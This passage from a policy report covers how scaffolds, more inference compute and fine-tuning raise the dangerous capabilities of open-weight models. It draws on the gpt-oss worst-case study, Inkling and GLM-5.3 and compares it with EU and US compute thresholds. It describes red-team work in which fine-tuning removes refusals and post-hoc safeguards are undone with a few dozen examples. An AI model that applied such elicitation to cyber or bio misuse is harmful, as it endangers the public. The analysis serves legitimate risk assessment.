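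The estimate is rough. Random variation alone gives it a 95% range of about 0.05% to 0.5%, which puts the user's chance of success anywhere from 40% to 99%. Errors in the four stage rates also multiply, so if testers overestimate each rate by 50%, the final figure is about five times too high.

Other errors don't shrink with more runs. The estimate may be too high because the model starts each stage from correct work, so its earlier mistakes don't affect later stages. It may be too low if users can find a route that skips the hardest stage. If the model never gets past one stage, the developer can again only count failures, though on a shorter task.

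A second kind of forecast fits a curve to scores at small budgets and extends it to large ones. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, did this for professional-level hacking exercises, using the formula

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α).

Here p is the success rate of one try and k is the number of tries. If α is 1, the tries are independent, and if it is lower, each further try adds less. The fitted curve reached 75% coverage at 367 tries. The researchers thought this many tries might be feasible on a private copy of some software but would probably deter attacks on live systems.

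Such forecasts are sensitive to small differences in the data. Suppose a model solves 20% of the exercises in one try. If α is 0.35, it solves 41% in 12 tries and needs about 185 tries to reach 75%. If α is 0.27, it solves 35% in 12 tries and needs about 870 tries to reach 75%. An ordinary test could easily fail to distinguish 41% from 35%. Also, coverage eventually approaches 100% under the formula, but the real curve levels off below that if the model can never solve some of the exercises.

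### Converting gains into training compute

A developer also needs to know roughly how much users' additions have helped in the past. Results on different tests are hard to compare, so *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts them into a common measure, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with some addition, and a model from the same family would need training compute C′ to reach that score without it, the gain is C′/C.

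For example, a GPT-3 model with about 6 billion parameters generated 100 answers to each mathematical word problem, and a verifier chose one. With the verifier, the small model beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had taken 26 times as much compute to train, so the verifier's gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference compute |
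|---|---|---|
| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | no increase |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | over 26 on word problems | 200 times |
| An agent scaffold that searches among solutions | over 10 on programming | 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | no increase |

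Most of the additions in the survey had gains above 5, and the fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They took these results from papers by other researchers, who may have chosen tests on which their methods did well. Some of the comparisons also used large models that had seen too little training text for their size, which exaggerates the gain. The estimated gain from step-by-step reasoning was much lower when calculated with data from another set of models.

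These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because current reasoning models already work step by step and their users can't get that gain again. The comparison of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, discussed earlier, gives a rough but newer figure. If Alibaba trained both models on the same amount of text, search improved the smaller one as much as using at least 48 times the training compute would have, though part of that gain may come from the large verifier.

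The measure is also unreliable when more training would barely help. For one mathematics benchmark, a simple extrapolation put the gain from fine-tuning and majority voting at 1.2 million, which Davidson and colleagues considered implausible. Many agent tasks have no meaningful figure, because a model without tools can't attempt them at any size.

### Why the gains don't multiply

Multiplying the first three gains in the table gives 9 × 20 × 26, or 4,680. If the gains multiplied this way, GPT-3 with all three additions would match a model trained with about 70 times the compute that Davidson and colleagues estimate for GPT-4, a level of performance GPT-3 never came close to.

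One reason is that different methods often fix the same mistakes. If step-by-step reasoning and a verifier each correct the same 30 errors, using both still corrects only 30. Methods can also help on different tasks. A calculator, for example, doesn't help with history questions. In DeepMind's AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, five changes to the fine-tuning of the 1-billion-parameter model raised the share of problems solved from 6.7% to 12.4%. Adding a better way of choosing among the answers didn't raise it further, and the share was then 12.2%.

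Multiplying the gains from separate methods can also underestimate the total, since some methods, such as repeated sampling and software tests, depend on each other. Developers therefore have to test combinations directly. In *forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, a preliminary study for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, Eli and Joel tried to predict future gains and concluded that the existing data were insufficient. They recommended running experiments on how methods combine and testing dangerous abilities directly instead of averaging across tasks.

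### Setting a margin for later inventions

Users will later have scaffolds and training methods that don't exist yet, so even thorough tests can't cover them. Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer, in which a developer takes protective measures before the model reaches the level considered dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of tries, and a threshold as reached if the model passed half of the tasks. A developer that can monitor users and withdraw access needs a smaller buffer, but the developer of an open-weight model can do neither.

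To choose the size of the buffer, a developer can take an open model from two years ago, repeat the tests people could have run then, and test it again with the best additions available now. If its score on a set of harmful tasks rises from 4% to 12%, the additions have tripled it. A developer that regards 15% as dangerous might then hold back any new model that scores above 5%.

This works badly for the most harmful tasks, where a model may score zero, because three times zero is still zero. The developer can instead set the limit on easier versions of the task, such as attacking a network with fewer defences, and treat success there as a warning. The easier version has to require the same skills, or the warning will come too late or for no reason. Too wide a margin can also withhold a useful model from everyone because of improvements that never happen.

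A developer judging marginal risk doesn't need a margin that covers all future inventions, because a new public scaffold would also improve the open models people already have, and stronger open models may appear before anyone invents it. But the gpt-oss study warns that a series of releases could gradually reach a dangerous level even if no single release adds much, so the developer also needs a limit on absolute capability.

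Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is more promising for extra inference compute, where researchers have found regular trends, than for scaffolds. But they think it is currently difficult to base safety decisions on such forecasts. They also recommend watching public leaderboards and code repositories after a release, and repeating the tests when new methods appear. For an open model, the results come too late to prevent the release, but the developer can still use them to warn defenders and correct the margin for its next model.

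### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), tests of an open-weight model should cover the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify it. OpenAI asked whether fine-tuning could raise gpt-oss-120b to "High" capability, the company's threshold for a significant increase in the risk of severe harm.

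*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker who has machine-learning expertise, suitable data and at least a million dollars' worth of processor time, but who can't train such a model from scratch. The researchers fine-tuned one version of the model for biology and another for hacking. They gave both versions a web browser and the hacking version a command line as well. They also tried several ways of using more inference compute.

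| Addition | Result |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and browsing, biology | substantial gains on many tests, partly because refusals stopped |
| Majority voting, biology | no gain on the one test reported |
| Fine-tuning and browsing, hacking | slight gain, within the margin of error |
| Imitating a stronger model's successful runs, hacking | no gain |
| Choosing the best of several proposed actions at each step, hacking | small gain |

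In biology, the fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's closed o3 model by one point on one of four internal tests and trailed it on the other three. On four tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, its average score was about the same as o3's and 3 to 5 points higher than that of DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It trailed o3 on every hacking test. On five simulated networks, every model tested scored zero unless it received hints.

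OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High capability, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b was too. The study's 2026 conference version describes the net new harm from the release as "limited". Its comparison with older open models is probably fair, or even favors gpt-oss's critics, because the researchers did not fine-tune the older models for harm and so may have understated what people could already do.

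The study tested fine-tuning much more thoroughly than scaffolding. Its scaffolds were basic, and the researchers acknowledge that subagents, specialised hacking software or combinations with other models might have raised the scores. Many of the hacking failures were general errors, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and giving up too early. Better scaffolds have prevented similar failures in other models, so the limited testing of scaffolds is a serious gap.

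Two results described earlier show what a developer can miss because of such a gap. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, solved hacking exercises by directing copies of GPT-5.2, and gpt-oss-20b found an old FreeBSD bug with AISLE's scanner. Both results came from systems the study hadn't tried, though neither shows that the models reached High capability. The study also concentrated on the larger model, so it gives no separate worst-case result for gpt-oss-20b, which fits on a home computer.

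### What outside reviewers could check

METR (2025) reviewed the methods of the gpt-oss study before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine of them, including five of the seven on drawing out the model's abilities but only two of the six on additional tests. METR had asked for curves showing how biology and hacking scores changed with inference compute, and it counted that request as met based on the voting results for one biology test.

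METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Without the thresholds, an outsider can check whether gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how close either model came to High capability.

The review was narrow. OpenAI asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The threat model also left out better-resourced groups, such as a biology company that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result for others to build on. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. It removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

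### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

In July 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, and Inkling-Small. According to the *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), the smaller model has 276 billion parameters and needs at least 180 GB of memory even when compressed, so it is not a small model in the sense used here.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of test. The company tested whether its models had dangerous knowledge and could apply it. Four outside organisations tested for misuse, harm to vulnerable users, dangerous technical abilities and loss of control. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests of biological, chemical and hacking abilities on them. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

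This fine-tuning had a narrower aim than OpenAI's. The company used it to test what the models could do once they stopped refusing, but doesn't describe training them to get better at biology or hacking, as a determined user might. Its published account also doesn't include scores for dangerous abilities, the number of tries per task or a comparison of scaffolds. Readers therefore can't tell whether the models failed after one try or a thousand, and can't add their own margin for what users might later get from them.

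Thinking Machines did look for good scaffolds when measuring ordinary ability. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports the score from the best harness, 63.8%, on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The safety claim would be much easier to judge if the company published the same kind of result for dangerous tasks, with the budgets used.

Independent rankings somewhat support the conclusion about marginal risk. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling* reports that Inkling led American open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's general index but trailed the best Chinese ones. People could therefore already download models that were stronger overall, though a general index doesn't measure dangerous abilities. Outside critics have focused on Inkling's factual errors and price, and nobody seems to have published a review of the safety tests comparable to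 METR's.

Thinking Machines describes its approach as a framework and not yet a complete release standard. It plans to publish more detail on its evaluations and the conditions under which it would stop a release.

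## How do release rules and policies allow for later improvement?

The EU, California and New York set their thresholds for AI safety duties mainly by training compute, and a small open model usually falls below them. Under an EU code, developers should account for improvements users make later, but the code applies only to models the EU classes as posing systemic risk. Some companies also consider scaffolds and fine-tuning in their own policies, but those policies focus on their strongest models.

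### Where a 30-billion-parameter model falls

At six operations per parameter per training token, a dense model with 30 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens takes

6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Rule | Threshold | The 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| EU guideline for a general-purpose model | 10²³ | 54 times the threshold |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 54% of the threshold |
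| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 5.4% of the threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | 5.4% of the threshold |

These totals exclude the compute that users add when they run the model. By Ord's rough rule, a tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to about a fivefold increase in training compute. The 30B model would therefore need about 2.4 times its usual inference compute to perform like a model at the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, and about 65 times to match one at 10²⁶. At the batch speeds given earlier, one RTX 5090 can generate 65 answers of 5,000 tokens each in about 15 minutes, but the extra answers help only on tasks where the user can identify a right one.

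A model below the thresholds can also have dangerous skills without much help. News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3-Flash has 18 billion active parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations before any further training. This model combined two known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40. Its 320 billion total parameters make it too large for a home machine, but it took less compute to pretrain than the 30B model in the example.

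### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The training total includes operations used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data before deployment, so distillation can add to a small model's total.

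The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's benchmark results, autonomy, number of users and "the tools it has access to". The Commission could therefore take a scaffold into account, but it would have to act on each model separately, and probably after users had downloaded it.

The EU AI Act exempts developers of open models from some of its documentation duties if they use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

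Users who modify a model rarely take on these duties themselves. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, they normally become the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 30B model, that threshold is 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The fine-tuning run that produced s1 took about seven processor-hours, or at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is roughly 1/70,000 of the threshold.

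The Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, deals with later improvement much more directly. Its safety chapter calls for tests with the inference compute, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning that a realistic misuser could apply. Developers must also leave a safety margin, of a size they choose, for weak elicitation and for capability gains after the assessment.

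All this applies only to models with systemic risk, so it does not apply to the 30B model unless the Commission designates it as one. The Code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it. Meta declined, but the Act's duties still apply to Meta. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the Code accounts for the difficulty of monitoring open models after release by putting more weight on safeguards and documentation beforehand.

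### The American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. If a developer of such models has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, which include an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model.

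The law sets no margin for what users add to a model, and it doesn't require a new test when someone else publishes a better scaffold. It does require large developers to explain how they revise their frameworks. Starting in 2027, a state department must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. A company like Meta may have to publish a framework because of its largest models without having to apply it to a 30B model.

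New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it uses the same compute threshold as California and a similar revenue limit. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Training the whole 30B model would cost roughly $7.5 million, assuming processors that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rent for $2 an hour. But distillation alone usually costs far less, so even that version might not have covered most small reasoning models.

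Illinois' SB 315 could reach the 30B model through training compute only with a threshold about 19 times lower than California's.

Lowering the thresholds would cover more small models without identifying which ones are dangerous. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, but further training raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4 to 54.4, according to Z.ai's model card. A threshold based on the base model's training compute would treat the two almost identically.

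### What developers have promised

Developers often revise their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers frontier models and distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in capability. It calls for tests with the best available scaffolds, and for fine-tuning if the company plans to release the weights. The gpt-oss study followed this approach but, as described earlier, tested scaffolds much less thoroughly than fine-tuning. The framework sets no fixed margin to allow for techniques invented later, and no schedule for retesting a model whose weights are already public.

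Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 includes a kind of margin, because it sets alert thresholds below the capability levels that the company considers critical. The company also tests models with scaffolds to approximate the systems that people will build. But the framework concentrates on the company's most powerful models, so it would normally leave out small open ones such as Gemma.

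Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required new tests every three months to allow for progress in tools and fine-tuning. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, relies on periodic risk reports instead.

In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to test its models with tools and scaffolds available at the time to someone who might misuse the models, but not with future ones. Özcan and colleagues note that the framework did not commit Meta to publishing its assessments, and that Meta released its Llama 4 models without a public assessment under the framework.

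Z.ai signed international frontier safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. Its model card for GLM-5.3 details the scaffolds, time limits and settings used for its hacking benchmarks but gives no results for the model's safeguards. Other Chinese developers have published even less about some of their releases. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models without presenting comparable evaluations.

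### What two weeks could do for GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and delayed the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Axios described a programme that limited access to selected security partners, but noze and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* described the model as available through Z.ai's API during this period. The delay therefore seems to have done more to stop people from running private copies than to stop them from using the model.

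While Z.ai held the only copy, it could still change the model, monitor its use and block users. It could also warn the maintainers of vulnerable software. On 18 August, noze counted 2,436 flaws in a public register linked to the announcement, of which 2,383 were still secret. Security researchers commonly give maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, so two weeks was probably too short to fix most of these flaws.

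Two weeks was also too short for some outside tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, says it finished assessing the earlier GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after its release. It published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, as Fasano and colleagues note, about three weeks after the weights came out. Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). To get such results before a release, a developer would have to give testers the model earlier or wait longer.

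The released version of GLM-5.3 still helped with cyberattacks when tested. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios. The model completed three at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. Z.ai may have removed other weaknesses during the delay.

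Open models had trailed closed ones on UK AISI's cyber tests by four to seven months, so a two-week delay lengthens defenders' head start by roughly a tenth. Z.ai also published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August, before the larger model's delay ended. It had begun an anonymous public test of GLM-5.3-Flash six days earlier.

Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 gives it some influence over companies that host the model. According to ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI*, the licence requires a security review for some hosts above a revenue threshold. This could encourage large hosts to look for misuse, but it does not affect people who run the model privately. The model card lists about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions.

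### Which proposals still work after release?

Governments and developers could go further than these rules. Proposals for doing so differ most in whether they have any effect once people have copies of the weights.

| Proposal | Effect once the weights are public | Cost to open research |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered release | None on existing copies | Some researchers need approval or lose access |
| Staged access | Only what the developer fixed beforehand | Delay, and no work on the weights until the last stage |
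| Filtering training data | The gaps in knowledge remain | The model may know less about legitimate science |
| Retesting | Warns defenders but cannot recall copies | Little |
| Monitoring at cloud providers | Reaches rented computers only | Less privacy, and possibly identity checks |
| Social resilience | Helps against any model | Almost none |

In a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers would need stronger evidence of safety to release more capable models. The report's web edition, *Beyond the binary*, gives AI safety institutes the main role in setting the thresholds because formal international standards take too long. Elsewhere, Özcan and colleagues suggest that only verified users might get the weights of the most capable systems, and only for approved purposes.

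Whether this would cover small models depends on how the institutes assign the tiers. The report warns against treating all open models alike, since some of the ten most downloaded were about 400 times larger than others. If the tiers were based on size, developers would remain free to publish small models. Testing models with good scaffolds and many samples could identify the few dangerous small ones, but it would cost more and would need repeating as scaffolds improve.

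Staged access begins with a hosted model and ends with public weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends monitoring use and effects at each stage. For a small model, monitoring would show the developer which scaffolds people build and what they achieve with them. The developer would learn less about misuse, because a careful misuser can wait for the public weights and run the model privately. Researchers who study a model's internals would also have to wait, unless the developer gave them early access to the weights.

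Of these proposals, only filtering training data changes the knowledge stored in a private copy of a model. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in work with EleutherAI and Oxford, removing harmful text before training was over ten times as effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning as defences added later. Users can undo current versions of those later defences in minutes with a few dozen training examples. The filtering took less than 1% of the model's training compute, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). However, it also removed many harmless documents.

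The results of filtering vary by subject. Casper and colleagues cite success in reducing knowledge of dangerous biology, but also a failed attempt with gpt-oss. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A scaffold can also undo some of the benefit by giving the model a search tool. In the work with EleutherAI and Oxford, a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. Filtering therefore protects best against misuse by people who don't know what to look for or can't find it.

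If a retest shows that a new scaffold has made an old model more dangerous, the developer can stop offering downloads or publish a safer replacement. Either step can slow the old model's spread but not end it. Stopping downloads works better when few people have the model. For a popular model, it may be too late by the time anyone runs a retest. Casper and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b at over three million downloads a month.

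To make society more resilient, Özcan and colleagues suggest stronger security for power grids and other critical infrastructure, and the DNA screening mentioned earlier. They also want experts in these fields to exchange information with AI safety institutes. These measures would protect people even if models improved in ways that testers had not anticipated, but they take years and many organisations must pay for them.

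### The case against restriction

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes their main arguments. The companies accept that open models carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that to find and repair weaknesses, defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also say open models make advanced AI more accessible and transparent.

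Hugging Face's response to the July break-in supports the argument that open models help defenders. The company turned to them after closed models misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and refused to help. Open models also help researchers. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with letting independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier.

Anthropic did not sign. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards and said the opposite was at least as likely. Each side's position suits its commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Google and Microsoft rent out computing, and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

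The case against restriction is stronger in one respect for small models, because people already have copies of many similar models that a new scaffold would also improve. Withholding one more may deprive researchers of it without making misuse much harder. A rule that counted every possible future addition would also have no clear stopping point, because a developer can't prove that nobody will ever find a better method.

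This argument weakens when a new model has a dangerous skill that existing ones lack. Early evidence of safety can also become outdated quickly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites a joint US and UK test from July in which Kimi K3, then a leading open model, never reached the most severe outcome on 41 exploit tasks. The paper suggests that the alarm may be greater than the threat. Within weeks, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which built complete exploits in about one in eight attempts when Anthropic tested it on the same benchmark.

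The letter opposes prohibiting open weights, which the EU, California and New York laws do not do. Governments could leave developers free to release a small model's weights but require them to test the model with good scaffolds and many samples, and to publish the budgets they used. By the earlier estimates, even a small developer could afford this for short tasks, but long attacks would need the cheaper stage-by-stage tests.
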